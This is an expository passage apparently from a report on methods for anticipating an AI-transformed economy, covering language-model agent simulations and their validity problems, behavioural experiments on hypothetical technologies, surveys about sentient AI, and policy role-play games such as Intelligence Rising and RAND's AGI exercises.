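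Suppose 100 paralegals and 100 dispatchers lose their jobs in the same month, and there are enough vacancies elsewhere for all of them. Each month, 20% of the paralegals still out of work find a job, because they can move into many other kinds of office work. Only 2% of the dispatchers do, because they have few other jobs they can move into. After a year, 7 paralegals and 78 dispatchers are still looking. A study that only measured which jobs AI can do would have rated the two groups the same.

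The model keeps the total number of jobs constant and changes only their distribution across occupations. This is reasonable for studying how ordinary automation moves people between jobs, but it excludes the worst outcomes of advanced AI by assumption. The links between occupations are also based on past moves, which don't show where people go when AI shrinks most of the neighbouring occupations at once. A modeller would have to guess at a new rule for that case.

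### How a language-model agent works

A *language-model agent* is a simulated person whose choices a large language model generates. Its main attraction is that the model can respond to situations for which nobody has written a rule. Researchers usually assemble such an agent from four parts, shown here for a laid-off paralegal.

1. *Persona.* The modeller writes a description: 52 years old, twenty years in the same law firm, careful with money, looking after an elderly father.
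2. *Memory.* The program stores what has happened to the agent so far, such as two rejected applications and a neighbour who retrained as a care worker, and retrieves whatever bears on the present decision.
3. *Prompt.* The program combines the persona, the memories and the current situation into a text that ends with a question. A care home offers a job at 60% of the old salary. What does the paralegal do? Some designs first ask the model to reflect, for example on what the employer is likely to want.
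4. *Action.* The model generates a decision. The program records it, fills the vacancy, changes the paralegal's income, and adds the news to the memories of everyone who would hear about it. Then the next turn begins.

One model can play everybody in a town, with a different persona and memory for each.

Park and colleagues made the design famous in 2023 with a simulated town of 25 such agents, often called Smallville. The agents kept daily routines, formed relationships and organised social events, and human observers judged their behaviour believable. Nobody could say whether the simulation was accurate, because there was no real town to compare it with.

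Park and colleagues next interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each, built an agent from each interview, and compared the agents' and people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Because people do not always give the same answer twice, everyone took the survey again two weeks later. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* reports that the agents matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own. If someone repeats 80% of their earlier answers, an agent at that level would match 68% of them. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reported on a less successful study, whose "digital twins" did not yet reproduce the views of the individuals they were based on.

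To simulate a society, researchers mostly need the group to behave correctly, even if some individuals do not. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) asked which components agents need in order to act as a group the way people do in the laboratory. In one experiment, a bystander sees somebody refuse to share $10 and can pay $2 to cut that person's winnings by $6. Human players later trust the bystanders who paid, and send them more money in another game. Agents without personas punished every time. Agents also sent similar amounts to punishers and non-punishers until Cross and colleagues added a step in which the agent considers what kind of person its partner is. Punishers then received 22% more.

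The researchers then used the finished agents to predict results under conditions that the original experiment had not included. When punishment was anonymous, the agents punished much less often but did not stop, which suggests that people punish partly for their reputation and partly out of conviction. The replication is weak evidence, because the researchers added parts until the agents reproduced a known result, and the model's training text may well have included that result. The prediction about anonymous punishment would be better evidence if an experiment with people confirmed it.

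### A simulated AI industry

Agents can also stand for institutions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI companies, an organisation that publishes benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), a regulator, four types of funder, the media and 51 groups of customers. A run lasts 40 rounds, each representing about a month.

A language model plays each company's strategy team and divides the company's budget among research, safety and product. The evaluator then publishes scores, some companies have accidents, and the customers, regulator and funders respond in turn. Fixed rules calculate the scores, the customers' choices and the market shares. Companies cannot see how much a benchmark rewards each ability, but they can infer it from their scores. Since the benchmarks do not reward exactly what customers need, a company can rise in the rankings without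 becoming more useful.

Dave and colleagues used this industry to test a popular proposal to keep a benchmark's questions and weighting secret so that companies cannot train for it. Secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues acknowledge that these gaps depend partly on the abilities, weights and customer needs they chose, and they offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses. Their result still gives evaluators who switch to secret questions a reason to check each benchmark separately instead of assuming that they all improve.

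### Two ways of predicting experiments

Social science experiments provide a harder test because they have results to compare against. Suppose researchers want to know whether an article about job losses makes Americans more supportive of a basic income. They show the article to half of a sample and an unrelated text to the other half, then ask everyone about a basic income. The difference between the two groups' average answers is the *treatment effect*.

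In a *Nature* study, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) predicted such effects by simulating the respondents. They had GPT-4 answer in the role of many different Americans, some of whom had seen the article and some of whom had not. The predicted effect was the difference between the two groups' average answers. They compared these predictions with 469 effects from 70 survey experiments with 119,330 human participants.

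*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. The *Nature* study also found a strong correlation, which remained high for experiments whose results were not public when GPT-4's training data ended. For 606 effects from 15 "megastudies", which test many treatments at once, correlations were lower but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

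Predicted effects can correlate highly with true effects and still be the wrong size. Predictions of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate perfectly with true effects of 1, 2 and 3 points, although each is double the true effect. GPT-4's simulated respondents systematically overestimated effects. A campaign could use them to choose the best of ten messages, but they would not reliably predict how many people it would persuade.

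*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) uses language models to forecast study results directly, without simulating people. The model receives the plan that researchers registered before their study and estimates the effect they will find, with a range. Vivalt tested six models on studies whose results came out after each model's training data ended. The newest, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 52nd percentiles of a bell-shaped distribution.

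The error is so small partly because most of the effects were small. Always guessing the average effect in the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082. The average squared error, which counts large misses more heavily, was 0.021 for the model, 0.035 for that guess, and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. The model's squared error was therefore about two fifths lower than that of the better simple guess. The ranges were also realistic. For five of the six models, ranges meant to include 80% of the results included 75% to 83%.

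These results are impressive and consistent with the recent success of AI systems in forecasting contests. But they come from studies with detailed plans, and such studies may be easier to forecast. Vivalt found that forecasts tended to be better when the plans were longer.

The two procedures support different conclusions. Ashokkumar and colleagues showed that simulated respondents can help predict how real groups respond. Vivalt showed that models can predict what economists will find, which could be true even if simulated respondents were useless for predicting how real people respond.

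Other comparisons suggest that simulating people often adds little to a forecast. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, gave GPT-4o the personas of 2,368 experts and had each persona answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters on inflation, growth and unemployment. The median simulated forecast was about as accurate as the human one, but GPT-4o's forecasts were just as good without personas.

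Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, found something similar for AI policy. They asked models which of 34 kinds of organisation, such as chipmakers, would gain or lose from each of 153 policies. With all three models, a single prompt covering all the organisations scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher than a separate agent for each, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Letting the agents read each other's answers and revise their own made almost no difference. The correct answers came from published expert analyses, so the test measures agreement with experts rather than with what eventually happened. Still, asking the model directly is probably better for anyone who only wants a forecast. The reason to simulate a population is to see how an outcome comes about, which requires agents that behave like people.

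### Too little disagreement

The experts simulated by Iadisernia and Camassa disagreed much less than human forecasters did. For predictions of the next year's inflation in the euro area, the standard deviation was typically 0.24 percentage points among human forecasters and 0.04 among the simulated experts. In a typical round, the middle half of the simulated forecasts were identical.

Language-model agents often differ from one another less than people do. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their agents' averages with human data, but only nine of those also compared how much the agents varied, and most of the nine found less variety than among people. Wu and colleagues attribute this to training, which rewards a model for producing likely text and so draws it towards an "average persona". The sample is small and its models are old, but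 newer models learn from text in much the same way.

A simulation whose agents are right on average can still get the outcome completely wrong. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with riots, and his argument also applies to strikes. Suppose 100 workers will each join a strike once enough others have. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one other, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first walks out, the second follows, and soon everyone is on strike. If all 100 workers instead had the average requirement of 49.5, nobody would go first and there would be no strike. The political power of workers in an automated economy could depend on events like this, and a simulation whose agents are too much alike would fail to predict them.

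Some social patterns can emerge without much variety among the agents. Schelling's agents all follow the same rule, and Wu and colleagues cite a simulation in which fairly similar language-model agents also segregated. A modeller therefore has to ask whether the result depends on unusual people.

### Convincing talk and fragile results

Language-model agents explain themselves so well that readers may take the explanations as evidence that the simulation is valid. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, call this the "fluency fallacy". Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, point out that developers mostly test whether an agent stays in character and gives sensible reasons. An agent can do both while making decisions in a way that no human would. Le and colleagues cite a review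 of 35 studies, 15 of which validated their output only by judging whether it seemed plausible.

Le and colleagues also tested whether the agents' arguments persuade other agents. In their simulation, agents that represent organisations propose joint actions to one another. The researchers replayed 121 accepted proposals under different conditions. Recipients took the proposed action 5.8% of the time when they saw no proposal, 35.5% when they saw the full pitch, and 40.5% when the researchers listed the action among the available options without any argument. The proposals worked by informing recipients that the option existed, and the arguments did not make them more likely to take it.

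Results can also depend on details that should not matter. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. Writing this persona as a bullet list instead of a paragraph lowered the cooperation rate of GPT-5.2 agents by 76 percentage points. The choice of format made a similar difference with Claude Haiku 4.5, about half as much with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and almost none with DeepSeek-V3.2, so a team that used only DeepSeek would have missed the problem. The format of the agents' memories had only small effects in the main tests.

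Population size is another seemingly harmless choice that can change a simulation's results, so a finding from a simulated town of 25 may not hold for a country. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, studied gossip as a way to discourage cheating. In a rule-based version, each victim told four other agents. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions in which an agent had heard something about its partner fell from 75% to about 1%, and gossip stopped discouraging cheating even though the agents behaved exactly as before. In a version with language-model agents, gossip led to ten punishments in a group of 8 and none in a group of 64.

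The models also change. In one of Wu and Xiao's tests, the share of agents who gave money to a stranger rose from about 60% to 93% within days, although the model's name stayed the same. The direction of an effect was usually more stable than its level. Similarly, Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 ranked effects in surveys well but exaggerated their size. For now, it seems sensible to trust a simulated population on which of two policies people would prefer, but not on how many would vote for it.

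### Proposed remedies

Some remedies only require better reporting. Wu and colleagues want researchers to report both the average across their agents and how much the agents vary, and to draw conclusions only about broad patterns when the agents vary too little.

Ye and colleagues propose audits that become stricter as the claim becomes stronger. Researchers exploring an idea can make do with a few checks, but those recommending a policy should repeat the simulation with several models and many reasonable variations. Researchers should also decide beforehand which changes ought to affect the result. A different network of friends, for example, may well change how opinions spread, in which case the finding holds only for some networks. But if the result changes when the prompt is reformatted as a bullet list, it reflects the software rather than the people being simulated.

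Wu and Xiao ask researchers to predict the results of an expensive simulation before running it. They estimate the effect of a social mechanism by multiplying the share of decisions it reaches by how much it changes behaviour in those decisions. Suppose bad gossip about somebody lowers the chance that others help them by 50 percentage points. If the gossip reaches 75% of decisions, helping falls by about 38 points. If it reaches 1%, helping falls by half a point, which researchers can work out without simulating ten thousand agents. A large difference between the prediction and the result would show that researchers do not yet understand something in the simulation.

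Taillandier and colleagues favour hybrids, in which explicit rules govern money, jobs and laws, and a language model handles only the decisions that are hard to write as rules. The simulated AI industry is built this way. Hybrids are easier to inspect, but Taillandier and colleagues warn that a rigorous economic framework can make untested simulated behaviour seem credible, which they call "physics washing". They consider language-model agents valuable in games and defensible for exploring ideas, but see no adequate basis yet for using them to make precise forecasts. Vivalt's results do not contradict this view, because they come from asking a model directly rather than from simulating a population.

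The most cautious proposal is to keep real people in the study. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* describes simulated respondents as sometimes close to human behaviour but unreliable, and looks for ways to use model predictions without substituting them for people. That works well for questions about today, but researchers studying an automated 2045 cannot compare the predictions with the behaviour of people living then.

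### From today's experiments to a society without precedent

We can learn something about a society in which AI can do most paid cognitive work from language models' success in predicting experiments. Ashokkumar et al. and Vivalt tested models on results that were not public when training ended, so memory alone is unlikely to explain the success. The models must have captured some regularities in how people respond to messages, money and rules. Some of these, such as concern for one's reputation, are probably old enough to survive a change of economic system.

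But predicting the results of a new experiment requires much less extrapolation from the training data than predicting how a new society would work. The participants in Vivalt's studies live under the same institutions as the people described in the training text, and they and nearly everyone they know expect to work for a living. Li and Tao note that simulations of hypothetical societies involve conditions that differ from those in the human data used to train the agents, and that the agents may generalise poorly to such conditions.

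Accuracy seems to fall as the task becomes less familiar. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a project in which GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of 319 field experiments with about 78% accuracy overall, but did worse on studies of gender and on those outside the West. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction means that one condition changes the effect of another. For example, a retraining grant might help people when vacancies are plentiful and do nothing when they are scarce. GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones may do better, but interactions are what a forecast about advanced AI most needs to get right. Economists have a fair idea of what retraining does now, but a forecast has to estimate what it will do when AI can also perform the jobs for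 which people retrain.

Experiments also leave most of society unchanged. If researchers give 500 people in a large city $1,000 a month, rents and wages there hardly move, and the neighbours still regard having a job as normal. If half a country loses its wages and receives a basic income instead, rents, wages and attitudes to work can all change, and each person's response depends on everyone else's. An experiment on 500 people can't measure these effects, so a simulation has to generate them through the interaction of its agents. Small changes in design have produced the largest errors in that interaction.

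The evidence therefore supports the first step of a simulation much better than the later ones. A model may predict reasonably well how paralegals would react in the first months after mass layoffs, because people have lived through layoffs before. But in a twenty-year simulation, each later step starts from the output of the previous one, and the agents are soon reacting to a world that no human has described from experience.

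A past transition would make a fairer test. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 1900, simulate the spread of electric power, and compare the result with what happened to factories and households. They would have much less text to train on, and would have to avoid steering the simulation towards an outcome they already know. Even so, a success would be more relevant to advanced AI than many more survey experiments.

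Until then, simulated populations can help with the running question mainly by showing which facts about people matter most. For employment, a modeller could ask agents with varied personas whether they would take care work at 60% of their old pay, compare their answers with those of real paralegals, and put the plausible range into a rule-based model of job changes. In the earlier example, if 20% of unemployed workers find a new occupation each month, 7 in 100 are still looking after a year. At 5%, 54 are still looking, and at 2%, 78 are. If the answers from different language models imply rates anywhere between 2% and 20%, the simulation cannot predict how many people will be out of work in 2031. But it does show that willingness and ability to change occupation are worth measuring now, among people whose jobs AI is likely to affect first. For political power, the strike example is a reason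 to ask workers how many others would have to walk out before they did, and to keep all the answers instead of the average.

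## Putting real people into imagined futures: experiments and role-play games

When researchers ask workers how they would act in an economy where AI does most paid cognitive work, such as how many others would have to strike before they joined in, the workers have to imagine that economy. There are two ways to help them. In a behavioural experiment, researchers show participants a description or a working imitation of a future technology and record what each one does. In a role-play game, also called a tabletop exercise, participants act as governments, companies or citizens and decide turn by turn how to respond to an imagined crisis.

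### Experiments on technologies that do not exist

Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) name such experiments and set out some rules for them in *The science fiction science method*. They start from the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can still steer it but know little about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people have formed habits and institutions around the technology that are hard to change. The paper gives social media as an example. If psychologists had built a mock social network before the real ones existed, they might have seen participants comparing themselves with more successful people or dwelling on moral outrage, and regulators could have acted earlier. Ethicists, lawyers and futurists do study technologies in advance, but mostly through case studies and expert panels.

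In science fiction science, researchers vary a feature of a future technology or a law that governs it (the independent variable) and measure what people think, choose or do today (the dependent variable). They randomly assign participants to versions of this future, so any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from the version each group saw.

Researchers could apply the design to paralegals by giving 600 people a dispute with a landlord and a mock app that offers legal advice (all numbers here are invented). They would tell everyone that the advice comes from an AI that is right as often as a lawyer. For half the participants, a named lawyer would sign each answer. Each participant would receive $10 and could spend $4 of it on a second opinion from a person. If 60% bought one without the signature and 30% with it, the signature would halve the demand for second opinions,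 while creating some work for whoever signs. A forecaster could use that result to estimate how quickly clients would accept automated legal work.

Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon had used the method before they named it. In their 2016 paper *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, they asked people what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing somebody. In one study, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Yet in another, participants were less willing to buy a self-driving car if the law made cars minimise deaths even if that meant sacrificing their passengers. Their median likelihood of buying one, rated from 0 to 100, was 21 under such a law and 59 if the government left the cars' decisions unregulated.

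Because of that gap, a law requiring self-driving cars to minimise deaths could increase road deaths. A hypothetical country might have 1,000 road deaths a year if everyone drove, 100 if everyone rode in self-driving cars that protect their passengers, and 90 if everyone rode in self-driving cars that minimise total deaths. If we treat the two medians as the shares of people who switch, which is crude, about 469 people would die each year without the law and 809 with it.

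The team followed up with the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors pairs of possible crashes and asked which the car should choose. The crashes differed in several ways at once, so the researchers could estimate how much weight people gave to each feature. Rahwan and colleagues report that they collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world and found differences between cultures. They believe this research influenced policy recommendations and legislation, but acknowledge that its influence is hard to trace because companies rarely disclose what research they use.

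The ratings of 59 and 21 measure intentions, and the researchers had described the dilemma to every participant. Somebody ordering a driverless taxi, as people in San Francisco could by 2024, probably thinks more about the fare. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how much the law would deter people in practice, but it shows how they might react if a publicised crash drew their attention to the dilemma.

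Experiments on cooperation with machines bear more directly on work. About a decade ago, researchers had people play games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma with self-interested software agents. People cooperated less with benevolent machines than with other people, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. Such agents were speculative then but are now in everyday use, so the findings can be checked. If customers today take advantage of a company's AI agent more readily than of its staff, the experiments correctly predicted their behaviour. They would also have identified a drawback of replacing staff that a model based only on machines' abilities would miss.

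### What can make the results wrong

Psychologists usually ask whether a laboratory result also holds in the outside world. In science fiction science, that world doesn't exist yet and may never exist. Rahwan and colleagues suspect that this has discouraged behavioural scientists from using the method, and they identify three ways a result can fail.

Participants may misjudge their future selves, since people are often wrong about how they will feel even in situations they know well. The technology may also turn out differently from the version in the experiment. Twenty years ago, researchers asked the public about using nanotechnology to enhance the mind, but nanotechnology then developed in other directions. Society may also change in the meantime. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, made people more willing to accept care robots.

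Researchers can make up for participants' poor imagination by making the simulation more realistic. If they provide only a short text, participants fill the gaps themselves, some of them from films, and end up reacting to different futures. A mock app leaves fewer gaps. One study used an app with recommendations supposedly from an AI master chocolatier. Virtual reality can put participants inside a self-driving car. In a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, a hidden person controls the machine. For example, researchers have built robot bosses that blink and move their necks automatically while an experimenter, watching through a camera, decides what they say. The most elaborate simulations are habitats in which volunteers live as if they were on Mars.

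More realism isn't always better, because a vivid simulation can lead participants to behave as the designers' vision of the future suggests they should. Realism also doesn't help if the technology turns out differently than the designers expected or if society changes.

To address those two problems, Rahwan and colleagues recommend choosing topics carefully. The technology should be close to ready, with at least a small working prototype. Its effects should appear within the length of an experiment, and it should change society moderately rather than completely. They suggest automated lie detection, which might make people quicker to accuse one another. They consider the end of ageing a poor topic because it would change too much at once.

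AI that does office work easily meets the condition about readiness, since much of it is already on sale. If it becomes advanced AI, it fails the other two, because its effects would reach almost everyone and take decades to unfold. Rahwan and colleagues therefore advise splitting AI into narrower applications, such as medical triage.

This makes the experiments feasible, but they leave the rest of society unchanged, as does an experiment that gives a basic income to 500 people. Someone who refuses an AI's legal advice today can go to a human lawyer and pay from a salary. In an economy where AI has replaced most office workers, the same person may have no salary, and the lawyer may have retired.

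### Societies that believe their machines can feel

The comparison of Hanson and Restrepo showed that what happens to labour's share of income depends on whether ems or AI systems count as workers or as property. Voters might answer that question differently if they came to believe that AI systems were sentient, meaning capable of positive and negative experiences such as happiness and suffering. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) argues that social scientists should study this possibility whether or not they think AI can be sentient, because large groups may come to believe it anyway. A society could tolerate suffering on an enormous scale if it underestimated AI sentience, or give up real benefits to protect machines that feel nothing if it overestimated it.

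*World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) analysed survey answers from 2,401 American adults, about half from 2021 and half from 2023. Respondents imagined a future in which sentient AI was widespread and answered six questions about it on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much).

| In this future, to what extent... | Average answer |
|---|---|
| do people use AIs as research subjects? | 3.43 |
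| do people exploit AIs for their labour? | 3.25 |
| is it important to reduce the share of unhappy AIs? | 3.05 |
| is the welfare of AIs an important social issue? | 2.94 |
| is advocacy for AI rights necessary? | 2.93 |
| do people treat AIs cruelly? | 2.79 |

The averages are all close to the midpoint of 3, but individual answers varied widely. Liberals, people who already saw some mind in current AI, and people who tend to attribute human qualities to machines gave higher answers to all six questions. The respondents' characteristics and attitudes explained 40% of the variation in answers about advocacy, but only 12% of the variation in those about exploitation.

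People who expected more exploitation also tended to see more need for advocacy, with a correlation of 0.49. They may have had a coherent picture in mind, like the conflict over farm animals, in which industrial use and a protest movement grew together. But the answers to all six questions were positively correlated, so some respondents may have just preferred the high end of every scale. Three of the questions were also about what would be important or necessary, and the answers to those may express respondents' own values rather than forecasts.

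Wording can also make a large difference. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 23.8% of respondents in the same survey project said AI could never be sentient, when they could also say they were not sure. When the 2023 survey asked respondents to guess how many years it would take, only 10.0% said it would never happen, and 20.0% said AI was already sentient. Some of the 23.8% were probably just undecided. All these answers are more than three years old, and people now have much more experience of talking to AI.

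Everyone in Pauketat and colleagues' survey imagined the same world, so it was not an experiment and can't show which features of that world would change people's behaviour. Researchers could find out by telling half the participants that scientists agree the machines can feel and the other half that scientists are divided, then giving everyone a simulated AI assistant to put to work. If the first group gave the assistant fewer unpleasant tasks, even when this reduced their own earnings, that would be better evidence about future labour law than a rating on a scale.

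### A session of Intelligence Rising

Surveys and most experiments study people one at a time, so nobody's answer changes anyone else's situation. Researchers cannot study political power that way, because what a government can do depends on how companies, rival governments and citizens respond. Armies have used role-play for such problems since Prussian officers developed war games in the late 18th century. The politics of advanced AI meets the three conditions that Avin and colleagues cite as making role-play most suitable: the outcome depends on the decisions of several parties, nobody has a clear list of the options, and large organisations may have to work together.

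Their game is called Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, report on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted between four and five hours on average. The games usually had 8 to 12 players, in four teams of two or three. Two teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Google and Tencent. Each team has a budget and three kinds of strength, called soft power, hard power and cyber power. A turn goes roughly as follows.

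1. The facilitator, who runs the game, describes the state of the world.
2. The teams negotiate, openly or in private messages.
3. Each team chooses two policy actions and describes them in its own words. It could tax a company, propose a treaty or spy on a rival. The limit of two forces a team to decide what deserves its attention.
4. Each team divides its research effort across a "technology tree", a chart of which discoveries lead to which others. One branch covers AI that models language and the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in complex environments. At the top is AI that would change society as profoundly as farming or steam power did.
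5. The teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and may keep some of them secret.
6. The facilitator works out the results of all the choices together. New AI products may bring "concerns", which are harms from a prepared list that players can try to reduce.

Suppose the American government uses its two actions to propose a treaty on AI testing and to protect its laboratories from spies. China rejects the treaty. Meanwhile, Google releases a system that replaces office workers, and the facilitator announces a wave of unemployment. On the next turn, the government can pay for a basic income and retraining, but then it has no action left to rescue the treaty. The players learn that two policies can compete for a government's attention even when it can afford both.

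When the game ends, the facilitator reveals what the teams kept secret, and the players discuss how well they pursued their goals and whether they disagree with any of the facilitator's rulings. Avin and colleagues value this step because players can challenge the facilitator's biases.

Avin and colleagues also print the final state of the world from an early, less structured game, in which three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. In the game's version of 2035, unemployment is 17.1%, most people are content because of a basic income and other social services, and several sources say that somebody has built AGI. China is preparing a small city on Mars. The facilitator decided the effects of technology and of the players' actions, so the unemployment figure is one person's judgement, is not meaningful to a decimal place, and does not answer the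 running question about employment.

### What the facilitators learned, and what they had put in

For their study, the three senior facilitators separately listed the lessons they drew from the games, and a fourth colleague then led a session to combine the lists. They report that races between the teams are destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depends on international cooperation. Agreements do emerge but are often fragile, and cyberattacks or unexpected crises can change the course of a game. In most games, the companies advanced faster than the governments could plan, and the governments mostly made policy in response to problems that had already occurred.

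Avin and colleagues had noticed similar behaviour in their earlier games. In almost all of them, players spent everything they could on more advanced AI, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had caused harm. Cooperation was easier if it started early or if everyone recognised a common threat, such as an unsafe technology that was nearly complete.

Some of these results come partly from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act first. The table separates what the designers built into the game from what the players did.

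| Reported pattern | Supplied by the rules | Contributed by the players |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outrun governments | Companies advance unless governments act; two policy actions per turn | Governments could act early but mostly reacted late |
| Teams keep pursuing more advanced AI | Research effort to spend each turn, on a tree that leads to transformative AI | They continued after earlier advances had caused harm |
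| Cooperation is needed to avoid catastrophe | Conditions under which all teams lose together | Whom to make agreements with, and whether to keep them |

The players' contributions are more informative, but the rules influenced those too. A government with only two actions per turn will struggle to act early. Designers could test how much this matters by giving governments four actions in half of the games. If the governments still reacted late, the cause would more likely be how people think about governing AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a classification of policy games that includes games in which designers vary the conditions and compare the decisions. They designed Intelligence Rising primarily for teaching, and did not vary the rules this way in the games they report on.

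They acknowledge other weaknesses. The facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they exchanged impressions throughout. Only 17 of the 43 games have a completed record form, so some of the evidence comes from memory. Groups found the game mostly by word of mouth, and at least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. These players know the subject, but they may have arrived expecting a race. None of the 35 games with a listed location took place in China, so the players who represented the Chinese government were probably mostly from outside China.

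### RAND's games about economic crisis

RAND uses a shorter format called "The Day After", which dates from studies of nuclear proliferation. Each AGI game takes two hours. Girven, who works on the games at RAND, reports 52 games in about a year, with nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per game. RAND has now run hundreds, according to its page *"Day After" AGI Games*.

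*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six games that used one of these scenarios. The players meet as senior American officials, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. They learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, an American company announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support. The players discuss options prepared by their staffs and recommend a course of action to the president.

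The players' recommendations depended heavily on their beliefs about AI. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow its progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. A game like this is a good way to learn why officials disagree, but not to find out which of them is right about AI.

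In November 2026, RAND published a synthesis of its games about the economy, the second report titled *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, Shenk and colleagues, 2026). It covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. The games used one of two scenarios, Economic Crisis or Business and Civil Society, in which advanced AI severely disrupts the economy. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could very quickly put entire categories of workers out of a job. Sytsma and colleagues conclude that the disruption could overwhelm existing safety nets and outpace every tool the government now has. They also collect the capabilities and plans, or "playbooks", that players thought a government would need to get through a period in which economic stability, public trust in institutions and control of the technology might all fail.

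The players in all 26 games started from scenarios about severe disruption, so their agreement that it would be severe adds little. Their judgement about the safety nets is more valuable, because people who run programmes or employ workers know things about those safety nets that the designers may not.

A simple calculation also supports that judgement. In most American states, unemployment benefits last up to 26 weeks. In the earlier example, 26 of the 100 laid-off paralegals and 89 of the 100 laid-off dispatchers are still looking for work after six months, when their benefits are about to end. The system was built for people like the paralegals, but if AI closes off the occupations they would normally move into, they will be in the dispatchers' position.

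The players seem more pessimistic than the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, who expected labour force participation of 55% in 2050 even with rapid AI progress. From 62.6% in 2025, that would be an average fall of 0.3 percentage points a year, which a government could probably manage, but the whole fall in a single year would be an emergency. Much of the apparent disagreement is therefore about speed, and fast change is built into a scenario that begins with a crisis. The RAND games are better evidence of what a government would lack in a sudden collapse of employment than of how likely one is.

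### What a game is evidence of

Researchers treat games as evidence. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, for example, cites games alongside interviews and published research when it finds that businesses and civil society are well suited to help manage the risks of AI. Whether researchers should use games this way depends on the conclusion they want to draw.

Some evidence supports using role-play to make predictions. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, asked people to predict decisions in real conflicts by imagining themselves in the other side's position. Novices were right 33% of the time and experts 31%, hardly better than the 28% expected from guessing. Groups that acted out the conflicts were right about 60% of the time. Avin and colleagues, who cite this research, explain that one person cannot think through how several parties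 with different goals will react to one another, but a group can act it out.

These conflicts had real parties, and the forecasters chose from a short list of possible decisions. A game about 2035 has neither advantage, because the designers have to invent the situation as well as predict the response. The results support using role-play to predict how a union and an employer will settle a dispute next month, but they provide little evidence about whether it can predict what either would do in an economy nobody has experienced.

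How often something happens in a game is also a poor guide to how likely it is in reality. Companies outpaced governments in most of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, but we cannot conclude that they will probably do so in reality, because the games are not independent samples of the real future. They share their rules, three facilitators and similar players, so we would mostly learn more about the game by running another hundred like them.

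A single game can still be strong evidence that a plan has a gap. Suppose the players decide to send emergency payments to ten million people who have just lost their jobs, then discover that no agency has bank details for half of them. If the players are right about the agencies, the gap is real no matter how unlikely the scenario was. Officials can check this after the game and fix the problem before they need to make the payments.

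The people who run these games mostly defend them as a way to prepare, and Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". The format's history gives this some support. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise that officials and business leaders played six times in 1995. The scenario was a war between Iran and the United States around the year 2000, with a threat to Saudi Arabia. No such war took place then, but attacks on computer networks became a permanent concern for governments, and participants who had thought about them in 1995 had a head start.

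Preparation still requires some forecasting. RAND presumably chose its nine scenarios because they seemed likely or bad enough to deserve the time. A poor choice can do harm, for example if officials who practise only for a race with China come to regard a race as inevitable. The defence also doesn't apply when somebody uses the results to support a forecast. The written scenario *AI 2027*, for instance, drew on tabletop exercises.

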